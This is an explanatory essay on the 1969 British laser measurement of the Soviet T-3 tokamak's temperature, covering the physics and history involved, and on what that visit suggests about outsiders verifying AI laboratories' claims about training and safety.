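# Checking a laboratory's breakthrough by visiting it: the 1969 British measurements on the Soviet T-3 tokamak and the verification of AI laboratories' claims

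## What happened in Moscow in 1969, and what is it compared with?

Nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Physicists have tried to control it on Earth since the 1950s. In 1968 Lev Artsimovich, who led fusion research at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, reported that the institute's T-3 tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic machine, had heated a gas to about 10 million degrees and held its heat far longer than any rival machine. Many physicists elsewhere doubted him, since no other machine had come close and a few very fast electrons can make such a gas seem hotter than it is. Artsimovich therefore invited Culham Laboratory, the British fusion centre, to measure the temperature for itself. According to *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, a history published by the international fusion project ITER, five people from Culham arrived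 in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of their own equipment. They fired a laser into T-3 and worked out the temperature from the scattered light. Most of their readings were around 10 million degrees, and laboratories in the United States, France, Japan and Germany soon turned to tokamaks.

AI laboratories also make claims that outsiders have trouble checking. A company may report that it trained a model in a certain way and reached a certain ability, or that a model will not help anybody build a weapon. One possible remedy, modeled on the Moscow visit, is to let doubters bring their own instruments. Whether this would work depends on what would count as an instrument in an AI laboratory and what exactly the visitors would measure with it.

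### Fusion, plasma and the tokamak

At the temperatures fusion needs, electrons separate from their nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma. ITER's *Making it work* gives three conditions for fusion in a laboratory: the plasma must be hot enough to give colliding nuclei the energy to fuse, dense enough for collisions to happen often, and confined for long enough. *Basics of tokamaks*, from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), puts the best temperature at around 150 to 200 million degrees and the necessary density above 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, which is far less dense than air.

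Physicists measure confinement with the energy confinement time, which is the plasma's heat content divided by the power needed to keep it hot. A plasma that holds 1,000 joules and needs 100,000 watts to stay hot has an energy confinement time of 10 milliseconds, however long the experiment lasts.

The three conditions combine into one figure, the triple product nTτ, where n is density, T is temperature and τ is the energy confinement time. Chuyanov (2009), in *History of Fusion*, gives a short derivation. Fusion power per unit of volume grows roughly as n²T², and the plasma loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ, so dividing the first expression by the second leaves something proportional to nTτ. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, point out that longer confinement can make up for low density, and higher density for short confinement, but neither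 can make up for a plasma that is too cold. They advise particular scrutiny of the temperature in any claim of this sort.

Plasma physicists state temperature in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt, about 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. NIST's *Energy Equivalents*, from the American standards institute, equates one kelvin with 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules. Dividing one by the other gives about 11,600 degrees per electronvolt, so a thousand electronvolts (1 keV) is about 11.6 million degrees. The electrons and the ions (the nuclei that have lost electrons) can have different temperatures in the same plasma, and in T-3 they did. Wurzel and Hsu's tables give these values:

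| Machine | Year | Electron temperature (keV) | Ion temperature (keV) | Density (electrons per m³) | Energy confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, Princeton | 1969 | 0.2 | 0.2 (inferred) | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0001 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| T-3, Moscow | 1969 | 1.05 | 0.3 | 2.25 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| ST, Princeton | 1971 | 1.45 | 0.5 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0034 | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ |
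| ITER (projected) | 2039 | not given | 20 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

T-3's triple product was about 200 times that of Model C, the leading American machine of a different design, and about 370,000 times smaller than the target for ITER. So the dispute was about which kind of machine deserved the next decade of effort, not whether Moscow had a working power source.

The 3 milliseconds in the table is lower than the figures in popular accounts. ITER puts the claimed confinement time above 10 milliseconds, and Chuyanov gives 10 to 20, but neither explains what the figure measures. The larger numbers may describe how long the plasma stayed hot, or they may come from other discharges.

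*On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) explains why a tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold its plasma. A charged particle in a strong magnetic field moves in a helix along a field line, so a field can keep a plasma away from the walls. Bending the field into a ring leaves the lines with no ends for particles to leak out of, but it also makes the particles drift sideways. Soviet physicists therefore drove an electric current through the plasma. The current's magnetic field twists the lines into helices, which cancels the drift, and the current also heats the plasma. A much stronger field from external coils keeps the plasma stable. Princeton's Model C was a stellarator, which gets its twist from the shape of the external field and needs no current in the plasma.

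### From Geneva to Moscow

Until 1958 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all kept their fusion research secret. Shafranov and colleagues recall that at the Kurchatov Institute even top-secret reports for a time used "goo" for plasma and "altitude" for temperature. In 1958 the three governments released much of their research for the second Atoms for Peace conference, which opened in Geneva that September. *Fusion Divided* (2024), a history of European fusion politics, notes that the release covered only magnetic confinement, which includes the tokamak. Research on compressing fuel with lasers or particle beams stayed secret because it was too close to the physics of thermonuclear weapons. Tokamak research had therefore been open for a decade before the British saw T-3, which must have made it easier to invite them.

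In the summer of 1968, the Soviet group presented the disputed results at an international conference in Novosibirsk, reporting an average electron temperature approaching 1 keV. Artsimovich made his offer to Bas Pease, the director of Culham, and by December Culham had a team: Nicol Peacock, Peter Wilcock, Mike Forrest, Derek Robinson and the technician Harry Jones. Corfield (2013), in *A fusion of minds*, counts four trips of about six weeks each between April and December 1969. By early August the team had used its laser on about 88 of the machine's short plasma pulses, known as shots. Robinson presented the measurements that year at a workshop in Dubna, near Moscow, and *Nature* published them in November. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) reports electron temperatures from 100 eV up to 1 keV and states that these agree with the results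 of other techniques "where direct comparison has been possible".

Princeton's physicists soon converted Model C into a tokamak, the ST in the table, and according to ITER it matched the T-3 results six months later.

### What an AI laboratory makes

A current AI model is a mathematical function with an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. For a language model, the laboratory's computers feed in a batch of text, have the model predict each next word, and compare its predictions with the actual words. They then calculate how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error, make those changes, and repeat the process with the next batch. A large run continues on thousands of chips for weeks or months.

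Every so often the engineers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, mainly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. In principle, somebody could also use the checkpoints to do a replay, which means loading one, repeating the recorded steps on the recorded data, and seeing whether the result matches the next checkpoint the laboratory reported.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. It may be a set of mathematics problems, or a staged situation in which the model has a chance to cheat. A safety property is a claim about what a model will not do, or will do only rarely, in stated conditions. An example is the claim that in ordinary use a model will give working instructions for a nerve agent in fewer than one conversation in a million.

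The claim about T-3 was positive, so one sound reading of 1 keV was enough to establish that T-3 could reach 1 keV. A safety property is a negative claim, that a model will not do something harmful. A thousand harmless answers don't establish how the model will respond to the next question, or to one nobody thought to ask. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of checking agreements on AI. A claim about a training result, such as that a run of a given size on given data produced a model with certain abilities, is mostly positive and so closer to Artsimovich's.

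### Four kinds of check

People who doubt a laboratory's claim can measure the laboratory's own machine, repeat the result on another machine, audit the records, or test a finished product. All four can be called "verification", but they support quite different conclusions.

The Culham team brought a new instrument, a laser, to the Soviet physicists' own machine. They had to open T-3 to fit windows for the laser, but they measured the same plasma the Soviet physicists had been describing. If a flaw in the Soviet methods had made the earlier readings wrong, the laser measurement would probably not have shared it. The measurement could not show that anyone else could build a machine as good.

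Princeton supplied that evidence when it repeated the result on another machine. Its success meant that the heat came from the tokamak design and not from something peculiar to T-3 or its crew. A failure would have been much harder to interpret, because a badly built copy and a false claim can produce the same poor results.

Culham could also have asked for the Kurchatov logbooks and redone the calculations in Britain. An audit of records can catch arithmetic errors, selective reporting and some kinds of forgery. It is poor at detecting misleading measurements recorded in good faith, which were a real concern with T-3.

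In 1969 there was no fusion power station to test. A customer could have judged one by metering its electricity, without knowing how hot the plasma was. AI laboratories, by contrast, do sell products, and anyone with an account can put questions to a released model. Such tests provide evidence about what the model does, but they reveal little about how the laboratory made it and nothing about its unreleased models.

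Three of these checks have fairly clear counterparts in AI. Auditors could read the logs of a training run. A second laboratory could train its own model by the same recipe, if it had the money and the first laboratory disclosed the recipe. Testers could run evaluations on a model through its public interface.

Measuring the host's own machine is harder to apply to AI. A T-3 plasma lasted a fraction of a second, and the crew could then make another. A big training run happens once, over weeks, and produces weights that last as long as somebody keeps them. So "the machine" could mean the computers during training or the weights afterwards. Visitors who ran their own evaluations on the weights inside the laboratory would come closest to the British with their laser, but they would be measuring the model, not the training. A replay of the training run does cover the training, but it relies on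 checkpoints and data that the host has saved, so it is somewhere between an audit of records and a fresh measurement.

Could outsiders carry out each kind of check at an AI laboratory? If a check came out well, would it support the claim about training, the claim about safety, or neither?

Candidates for the visiting team already exist. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a government institute to study the most serious risks from advanced AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes an Australian policy researcher who considers the institute a model for other countries, and Australia has since opened its own centre.

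### An analogy, not an existing proposal

Nobody seems to have proposed the T-3 visit as a model for inspecting AI laboratories. The closest work is *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (Heninger, 2025), an essay by a former fusion researcher that discusses racing but not inspection. Heninger argues that the two industries face similar incentives but have chosen different cultures, cooperative in fusion and competitive in AI. Artsimovich's invitation and Culham's acceptance are an example of the choices that made fusion cooperative. Some readers replied that the incentives are not at all similar, since the first company to build a very capable AI might take nearly all the rewards.

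Writers on AI verification have looked instead to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cite precedents including the failed postwar plan for international control of atomic energy, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the arms control treaties. The review does not mention the T-3 visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that the main foreseeable obstacles to checking AI training through its chips resemble ones that arms control managed, given enough preparation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tried out seismic methods for monitoring a limit on nuclear tests.

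These precedents concern compliance with a rule. An arms inspector looks for something the host may be hiding, whereas Artsimovich badly wanted other people to see his results. A company that boasts of a training result is in roughly the same position as Artsimovich, but one that declares its model safe may be equally welcoming to visitors or may have reasons to hope they don't look too closely.

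## What did the Soviet physicists claim, and why was it doubted?

### ZETA

Fusion physicists had a recent reason to distrust claims of surprisingly high temperatures. The British had made such a claim themselves in January 1958 and had to retract it within four months.

Their machine, ZETA, was at Harwell, the atomic research establishment in Oxfordshire, and was then the largest fusion device in the world. It was a pinch machine, in which a very large current ran through a ring of gas and the current's own magnetic field squeezed the gas away from the walls. According to ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018), plasmas in earlier machines had rarely lasted more than a few microseconds, while ZETA's lasted more than a millisecond. In August 1957 the operators replaced ordinary hydrogen with deuterium, its heavier form, and raised the current to 200,000 amperes. On the evening of 30 August, ZETA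 began to emit large numbers of neutrons.

When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce either helium-3 and a neutron or tritium and a proton, so a hot enough deuterium plasma should emit neutrons. The motion of atoms also spreads out the wavelengths of the light they emit, and the team used the width of that spread to calculate a plasma temperature of several million degrees. Shafranov and colleagues give the figure as 300 eV, about 3.5 million degrees, and ITER gives five million. The number of neutrons was about right for a plasma that hot, so two different kinds of measurement seemed to support each other.

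On 24 January 1958 Sir John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, told 400 journalists that the neutrons had appeared in roughly the expected numbers but that nobody had proved where they came from. When the journalists kept asking, he said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from fusion, and the next morning's *Daily Sketch* announced "A Sun of our own!"

A neutron counter detects that nuclei have fused, but it doesn't show why they collided hard enough to fuse. In a plasma that is hot throughout, the nuclei move at random and the fastest ones fuse. But a pinched plasma is unstable. It kinks and ripples, and the ripples create strong electric fields that can accelerate a few nuclei to high speed. When these hit slower nuclei, they fuse and release neutrons, even though the plasma as a whole is far too cold for fusion. This is useless for generating power because accelerating the few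 nuclei takes much more energy than their reactions release.

Lyman Spitzer, who had invented the stellarator and founded Princeton's fusion programme, was suspicious from the start. He calculated that ZETA could not have put energy into the gas fast enough to reach the stated temperature, and he wrote in *Nature* that "some unknown mechanism would appear to be involved". Three other Americans, Stirling Colgate, Harold Furth and John Ferguson, estimated the temperatures of all the known pinch machines from how well their plasmas conducted electricity. Their estimates were about a tenth of the temperatures inferred from the neutrons.

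In February and March 1958 Basil Rose, who worked on a particle accelerator in the same hangar at Harwell, used a cloud chamber to measure the energies and directions of ZETA's neutrons. Neutrons from a uniformly hot plasma should be the same in every direction. Rose found a clear difference along the direction of the current, and the difference reversed when the current did. This proved that the neutrons came from nuclei that electric fields had accelerated. TIME reported the correction by Basil Schonland, a Harwell director, who attributed the neutrons to fast atoms hitting slow ones.

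Bas Pease, the Culham director who later accepted Artsimovich's invitation, was one of the twelve people who wrote the ZETA paper, *Controlled release of thermonuclear energy* (Thonemann, Butt and colleagues, 1958). In his foreword to Hendry and Lawson's *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960* (1993), he wrote that the excitement of the research "overrode the judgement of the commanders". He therefore knew from experience how a competent laboratory could misinterpret the results from its own machine.

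### Kurchatov's lecture and the Geneva conference

Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet nuclear programme, had warned of this mistake in a lecture at Harwell on 26 April 1956, *The possibility of producing thermonuclear reactions in a gaseous discharge* (Kurchatov, 1956). He was visiting with the Soviet leaders Khrushchev and Bulganin.

Fusion research was still secret then. Hendry and Lawson trace the British secrecy to 1950, when Cockcroft argued that a fusion machine might supply enough neutrons to turn uranium-238 into plutonium for bombs. That same year the British convicted Klaus Fuchs, a Harwell physicist, of spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs knew all about the fusion work, so the new rules partly covered information the Soviets already had. The Soviet programme also began largely as a way to make bomb material. Stalin approved it in 1951, soon after a false claim of success from Argentina.

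About 300 physicists came to hear Kurchatov. According to ITER's *60 years ago* (2016), they discovered that the Soviets had been working along much the same lines as the British and the Americans, with the same unexplained results. Margerison's newspaper report from that June, *International Race to Harness Atomic Fusion*, mentions that Kurchatov had packed a bundle of illustrated brochures of the lecture in English and Russian.

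Margerison also passed on the warning that the Soviet physicists had once detected radiation they took for a sure sign of fusion, and then traced it to another process. Shafranov and colleagues date the episode to July 1952, when counters in Nikolai Filippov's group picked up neutrons from a deuterium pinch. Artsimovich demanded extremely thorough checks, and the hope soon collapsed. Cockcroft knew this history and referred to the Russian experiments at his press conference, before the journalists wore him down.

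Artsimovich remarked in a survey of the Soviet work, *Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Reactions in the U.S.S.R* (Artsimovich, 1958), that a neutron might be "the dubious offspring of some disreputable acceleration process". He added that this could upset the press but should not disturb scientists.

Hansard (1956), the record of Parliament, records that the MP William Warbey asked on 2 May whether Britain could now publish information equivalent to what Kurchatov had disclosed in his lecture. Two weeks later, the minister R. A. Butler told James Callaghan that the lecture did not call for any special acceleration in releasing research (Hansard, 1956). The main release came only at the Geneva conference, after the ZETA embarrassment. Smirnov (2009), in *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990*, counts 105 fusion papers there, which showed that the separate secret programmes had arrived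 at nearly the same ideas. The programmes had also all run into instabilities, and Braams (1974) recalls in *Status of Thermonuclear Research* that the newly published results made it clear these would be one of the major problems.

At the conference, which Artsimovich called "a fair of ideas", Spitzer's stellarator attracted the most attention. Kurchatov was so impressed that he pressed his own staff to build one in place of the half-finished T-3. T-3 survived after Vitaly Shafranov and his colleague Stanislav Braginskii made the case for the tokamak. They argued that a tokamak has a wider chamber than a stellarator of the same length, so the walls disturb the plasma less, and that it carries a larger current, which was then the only available means of heating.

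### Why hot plasma was supposed to leak

In the simplest theory, a charged particle leaves its magnetic field line only when it collides with another particle, and each collision moves it sideways by no more than about the radius of its circle around the line. For the reactor that Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm sketched in 1950, that radius was about a centimetre for a deuterium nucleus and less than a millimetre for an electron. Particles deflect one another less often in a hotter plasma, so heating the plasma should slow the leak of particles across the field. Doubling the magnetic field should cut the leak to a quarter.

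Real plasmas leaked much faster. In the 1940s the American physicist David Bohm had studied electric arcs in magnetic fields and proposed a different rule:

D = kT / 16eB

Here D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly particles spread across the field, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, e is the charge of an electron and B is the strength of the field. With T in electronvolts and B in tesla, D is T/16B square metres per second. A plasma column of radius *a* drains away in roughly *a*²/5.8D, often called the Bohm time. The number 16 came from experiment, and nobody had derived it satisfactorily.

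Bohm's formula has T in the numerator, so a hotter plasma leaks faster. For a column 15 centimetres in radius in a field of 2.5 tesla, roughly the size and field of T-3, the Bohm time is about 1.6 milliseconds at 100 eV and 0.16 milliseconds at 1,000 eV. The Bohm time increases only in proportion to the field, and making the machine bigger soon becomes expensive. Sakharov's reactor was to have a plasma 2 metres in radius, a field of 5 tesla and a temperature of 100 keV, and by Bohm's formula it would have lost its plasma in about half a millisecond. Artsimovich wrote in 1958 that a reactor might have to hold its fast particles for several seconds or even tens of seconds.

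By the early 1960s many physicists thought that every ring-shaped machine would leak plasma this way. The best evidence came from Princeton's Model C stellarator. In Spitzer and Frieman's *Report from Culham*, Spitzer wrote that its losses matched Bohm's formula over wide ranges of field, temperature and density. The losses were the same whichever heating method was used, and even with no heating. If all ring-shaped machines leaked like this, a fusion reactor of that shape was hopeless.

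### The claim of 1965

In September 1965, at an international conference at Culham, Artsimovich announced that his tokamaks confined plasma for longer than Bohm's formula predicted. Shafranov and colleagues quote him as putting the confinement time at "almost 10 times the Bohm limit", but Mirnov, who was responsible for the magnetic measurements on T-3, remembered the factor as three.

They may have meant different quantities. Mirnov's factor of three refers to energy. Spitzer's review, published that December, gives the loss of *particles* from the largest tokamak as about a tenth of Bohm's value. Both numbers could be right, because a plasma can lose heat faster than particles, since it also radiates and hot electrons can change places with cold ones. Smirnov does give a factor of about ten for energy, but he is describing the period's tokamak work in general, not the 1965 announcement.

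Spitzer thought the conference's evidence on ring-shaped machines did not form a consistent picture, and Shafranov and colleagues report his conclusion that even a factor of ten did not prove the absence of Bohm diffusion. His doubt was reasonable, because Model C lost plasma at about Bohm's rate and Princeton's smaller stellarators at about three times that rate, so the known machines already differed by a factor of thirty. Tokamaks could have been subject to Bohm diffusion too, with a smaller constant. To rule this out, the Soviet team needed to show good confinement in a really hot plasma, and that depended on how they measured the temperature.

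### Two thermometers that disagreed

Their older method estimated the plasma's temperature from its electrical conductivity. Fast electrons are harder to deflect than slow ones, so a plasma's resistance falls as it gets hotter, in proportion to 1/T^(3/2). Spitzer had helped to work out this relation. The experimenters calculated the resistance from the current through the plasma and the voltage that drove it, then used the resistance to calculate the temperature.

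The calculation assumed pure hydrogen. In practice, a plasma knocks heavier atoms off the chamber walls, whose nuclei carry more charge and deflect electrons more strongly. Ripples in the plasma can also obstruct the current. Both effects raise the resistance, so the calculation underestimates the plasma's temperature.

In the early 1960s the team found a reason to look for something better. Small magnetic probes around T-3 showed the plasma ring shifting outward during a pulse, which meant that its energy was growing. The probes could not distinguish heat from the magnetic energy of the current, however, and Artsimovich proposed using diamagnetism to separate them. Charged particles circle in the direction that weakens the magnetic field inside their orbits, so a hot plasma pushes a little of the field out of itself. A loop of wire around the plasma picks up the change. To a first approximation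 the field falls by the fraction

ΔB/B ≈ μ₀p/B²

where μ₀ is the magnetic constant and p is the plasma's pressure, which is proportional to its density times the sum of its electron and ion temperatures. At the density and temperatures listed for T-3 in the table above, in a field of 2.5 tesla, this comes to about one part in a thousand.

Such a small signal was very hard to measure. The experimenters also had to allow for the field of the plasma's own current, and the flywheel generator that powered T-3's coils produced electrical noise that hid the signal. Filtering out the noise took almost two years. Ksenia Razumova succeeded first on a smaller tokamak, TM-2, which ran on capacitors that produced less noise. T-3 gave its first reliable reading just before the Culham conference. Combined with a separate measurement of the density, that reading gave an average electron temperature of 400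 to 600 eV, three or four times the figure from the conductivity method.

A plasma's resistance is inversely proportional to T^(3/2), so if the diamagnetic temperature was right, three or four times higher than the one from conductivity, the plasma was resisting the current five to eight times more than clean hydrogen should. The Soviet physicists could attribute this to impurities and ripples. An outsider could equally well suppose that the conductivity figure was about right and that something was inflating the diamagnetic one. After all, in 1958 the Americans had used conductivity to show, correctly, that the pinch machines were much colder than their owners believed.

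An error in the temperature would also have undermined the claim about confinement. If the plasma were ten times colder than the experimenters thought, it would hold a tenth of the heat, so its energy confinement time would be ten times shorter, while Bohm's formula would give a time ten times longer. The ratio of the two times therefore depends on the square of the temperature. T-3's energy confinement time of 3 milliseconds at about 1 keV was about twenty times the Bohm time. If the true temperature had been a tenth of that, the same measurements would have put T-3 at a fifth of the Bohm time, which is worse than Model C.

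### Novosibirsk and the runaway electrons

Artsimovich went further in August 1968, when he told the Novosibirsk conference that T-3 and a second tokamak, TM-3, had passed 10 million degrees. In ITER's *August 1968*, Jean Jacquinot, then a young French physicist and later head of France's fusion research, remembers the talk as a thunderclap.

Artsimovich also presented a rule for how the confinement time changed with conditions, which was nearly as hard to accept as the temperature. Mirnov and his colleague Gorbunov had begun working it out from the T-3 data in the winter of 1967. They found that the energy confinement time rose in proportion to the plasma current, rose more slowly with density, and did not depend on the strength of the main magnetic field. Under Bohm's formula, the time should have been proportional to that field, and under the theory of simple collisions, to its square.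 The result fitted neither, and Mirnov was accused of incompetence. Albert Galeev and Roald Sagdeev did not publish a theory that gave the larger role to the current's magnetic field until 1968.

According to Smirnov, Spitzer had said before the conference that the Soviet techniques could not give trustworthy temperatures. Jacquinot recalled that at Novosibirsk Mel Gottlieb, the director of the Princeton laboratory, heatedly told Artsimovich, "You must have measured the temperature of runaway electrons."

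The electric field that drives a tokamak's current pulls on every electron, and collisions hold the electrons back like friction. This friction weakens as an electron speeds up, because a fast electron passes the others too quickly for them to deflect it much. Above a certain speed, the pull exceeds the friction, and the electron keeps accelerating until the field ends or the electron leaves the machine. Such runaway electrons may be few, but each can carry hundreds of times the energy of an ordinary one. Suppose that 99 of every 100 electrons belong to a plasma at 200 eV, with an average energy of 300 eV each, and the remaining one has 120,000 eV. The average over all 100 is then about 1,500 eV, the same as in a plasma at 1,000 eV. An instrument that responds only to the total energy would give the same reading for both plasmas.

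This was the same mistake as ZETA's, with electrons in place of nuclei. The objection was serious, although the diamagnetic method was partly protected against it. The method responds to motion across the magnetic field, and runaway electrons travel mostly along the field, so they could distort the reading much only if they scattered sideways. Nobody outside Moscow could say how much they scattered.

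Gottlieb proposed testing for runaway electrons by putting a wire into the plasma. Runaways circle the ring repeatedly, so they would soon hit the wire and stop. If they were causing the high reading, the measured temperature would then drop. But a wire would also cool and contaminate a plasma that really was hot, so a drop would have been weak evidence of runaways.

The Soviets replied that their published figures were conservative. Valery Chuyanov, who worked on a different type of machine at the Kurchatov Institute, told ITER decades later that they were "lower than what our unsophisticated instruments had actually measured". This partly answers a charge of exaggeration, but not Gottlieb's objection. If a few runaway electrons had multiplied the reading by five, a slightly lower figure would still have been far too high.

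There was reason to take both sides seriously. Spitzer had a rival machine to defend, but he had also been right about ZETA when most of the press and many physicists were wrong. Artsimovich had been right too. He dismissed the British claim as soon as he read it, and his own laboratory had detected neutrons in 1952 that turned out not to come from thermonuclear fusion. More readings from the same instruments were unlikely to change either man's mind. Lasting progress required an instrument that could distinguish the ordinary electrons and measure their speeds. The Culham team's laser could do this, and its measurements later supported the Soviet temperatures.

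## How did the British team measure the plasma?

### The invitation

Artsimovich probably made his offer in two stages. ITER places it after the Novosibirsk conference of August 1968. Connor and Windsor (2011) date it to 1967 in *Derek Robinson*, a memoir of one of the British physicists, and write that the two sides met at Novosibirsk and agreed to follow it up. Both accounts can be right if Artsimovich first suggested the idea in 1967 and Pease took it up once the new T-3 results had made it urgent. Pease may not have had the authority to send a team in 1967, because he became director of Culham only in 1968, according to The Independent. The two men had first met at a conference in Stockholm in 1956.

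Artsimovich had a technical reason to ask Culham. Hughes (1962), in *A New Method for the Determination of Plasma Electron Temperature and Density*, noted that nobody had yet observed free electrons scattering light in a laboratory plasma, because the effect is weak and no lamp was bright enough. The newly invented laser was bright enough, and Hughes proposed using one to measure a plasma's temperature. In 1964 Mike Forrest, later a member of the Moscow team, and two other physicists published an observation of the effect made with a ruby laser. Derek Robinson and two colleagues then used the method on ZETA, the machine behind the mistaken fusion claim of 1958, and found an electron temperature of 172 eV, or about 2 million degrees. Connor and Windsor describe this as the first use of the laser method in a ring-shaped machine. The result confirmed an earlier microwave measurement, so the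 British had checked the laser method against another method before using it in Moscow.

### Robinson's year in Moscow

Robinson reached Moscow about six months before the laser did. He was to spend 13 months at the Kurchatov Institute under its existing exchange agreement with Culham. His employer, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), required that he be "accompanied by a reliable person". He met this condition by marrying Marion Quarmby, a chemist at Harwell, in March 1968. The couple took a crash course in Russian and arrived in October, about six weeks after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia.

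They lived in a flat near the institute and needed permission to travel more than 50 kilometres from Moscow. Soviet officials refused them even small concessions, including some that Artsimovich requested. Somebody was apparently listening to them. ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War* retells a story from Forrest's memoir, *Lasers Across the Cherry Orchards*, in which the Robinsons remarked at breakfast that a kitchen bulb had burnt out. When Marion came back from shopping, she found a new bulb in the socket.

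Robinson also developed digestive trouble, probably a stomach ulcer, and the British Embassy's doctor advised him to go home. He refused because leaving would have put the project at risk. He spent his days on the tokamak experiments and his evenings on calculations of plasma stability. By the time his colleagues arrived in the spring of 1969, he knew the machine and the people who ran it.

Nicol Peacock, a specialist in the light that plasmas emit, led the team. Forrest and Peter Wilcock brought experience with lasers and instruments. In *Mission to Moscow*, UKAEA's anniversary account, Forrest recalls that the trip needed top-level clearance, which is unsurprising, since the Kurchatov Institute had been the home of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. The newcomers' arrival made life slightly easier for the Robinsons, because Soviet officials now regarded the British as a delegation and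 applied different rules to them.

A Soviet physicist, Volodya Sannikov, worked with the team. Forrest's own publication list, *List of Refereed Papers by Dr Michael J. Forrest*, names him as the fifth author of the *Nature* paper, after Peacock, Robinson, Forrest and Wilcock. The visit was therefore a joint experiment in which the British supplied the instrument and their hosts supplied the plasma and some of the labour.

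The site was awkward for the team's five tonnes of equipment. The laser was to stand in the basement under T-3, where the team could feel the huge flywheel generators shaking the floor. Forrest wrote that the sand beneath the concrete had sunk, leaving the floors "to act like the skin of a drum". The vibration was a serious problem because the laser beam and the detector's line of sight had to cross at the same small patch of plasma on every shot. The team set up vibration-proof benches for the laser, fitted the ring's new windows and a collimator (a device that admits light from only one direction), and aligned the beam through a long series of optical parts. ITER quotes Forrest as recalling that the hosts grew impatient and that nerves "were getting frayed".

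### How scattered light gives a temperature

When a laser beam enters a plasma, its oscillating electric field shakes the free electrons, which then emit light in other directions. Physicists call this Thomson scattering, after J. J. Thomson. The field also acts on the nuclei, but even the lightest nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and hardly moves, so nearly all the scattered light comes from the electrons. The laser could therefore measure the electron temperature but not the ion temperature.

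An electron at rest would scatter light at the laser's own wavelength. A moving electron changes the wavelength twice, through the Doppler effect that raises the pitch of an approaching siren. It meets the laser's waves more often if it is moving towards the laser and less often if it is moving away. Then it sends out new waves while moving towards or away from the detector. Honoré (2025), in *Physics & diagnostics in Tokamak plasmas*, works through the physics, and to a good approximation the two changes add up to

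Δλ = 2λ₀ sin(θ/2) × v/c

Here Δλ is the size of the shift, λ₀ is the laser's wavelength, θ is the angle between the laser beam and the scattered light that reaches the detector, and c is the speed of light. The symbol v is the electron's speed along the line halfway between the direction back to the laser and the direction to the detector. Motion across that line does not affect the shift.

In a plasma with a definite temperature, the electrons' speeds along any such line follow a bell curve. Many electrons are moving slowly along it in one direction or the other, and few are moving fast. The scattered wavelengths therefore form a bell curve too, centred on the wavelength of the laser, and a hotter plasma gives a wider curve. Its height falls to 1/e of the peak, about 37 per cent, at the speed √(2kT/m), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and m is the electron's mass. Putting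 that speed into the first formula gives the half-width of the curve:

Δλ(1/e) = 2λ₀ sin(θ/2) × √(2kT/mc²)

The energy equivalent of the electron's mass, mc², is about 511,000 eV. The team's ruby laser produced deep red light at 694.3 nanometres (nm). If the detector viewed the plasma at a right angle to the beam, 2 sin(θ/2) is 1.414. At 1 keV the square root is √(2,000/511,000), or 0.0626, so a typical electron moves at about 6 per cent of the speed of light. Multiplying 694.3 by 1.414 and 0.0626 gives a half-width of 61 nm. At 100 eV the same calculation gives 19 nm. Barth (1987), in *Tangential Thomson Scattering*, reduces this calculation to a rule for a ruby laser at 90 degrees: the half-width in nanometres is 1.936 times the square root of the temperature in electronvolts.

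The half-width of 61 nm for a plasma at 1 keV assumes a scattering angle of 90 degrees. Barth treats that angle as normal with a ruby laser, but neither Connor and Windsor nor Honoré states the angle used on T-3. At 60 degrees, the half-width would be 43 nm. The experimenters knew their own geometry, so the missing detail adds no real doubt to their result.

A rough measurement was enough to tell a hot plasma from a cool one. At a scattering angle of 90 degrees and 40 nm from the laser's wavelength, the curve of scattered light is at 65 per cent of its peak for a plasma at 1 keV, but only 1.4 per cent for one at 100 eV. According to Honoré's lecture, the team measured the scattered light at ten different wavelength shifts and fitted a bell curve to the results. The fit also tests the assumption that the electrons have a single temperature, because the points would not lie on a bell curve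 if they didn't. A small group of runaway electrons would add only a little light, spread thinly over a very wide range of wavelengths. An exact temperature requires an accurate width, because the temperature depends on the square of the width, so a 10 per cent error in the width causes an error of about 20 per cent in the temperature.

The calculation also needs very little plasma theory. The electrons in T-3 circled magnetic field lines, but in a field of 2.5 tesla the laser light oscillates about 6,000 times during each circuit, so the calculation can treat an electron as moving in a straight line. Electrons in a plasma also influence their neighbours, which could disturb the pattern. At T-3's temperature and density they do so over distances of about 50 micrometres, some 70 times the wavelength of the light, so on the scale of the wavelength each electron scatters independently. Relativity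 was a slightly greater concern. According to Honoré, it starts to shift the curve towards the blue at about 1 keV, so T-3 was at the edge of the range in which the simple formula works.

The Soviet methods had given a single average temperature for the whole plasma. The laser measured the temperature only where its beam crossed the detector's line of sight, and the team could move that point to take measurements at several distances from the centre.

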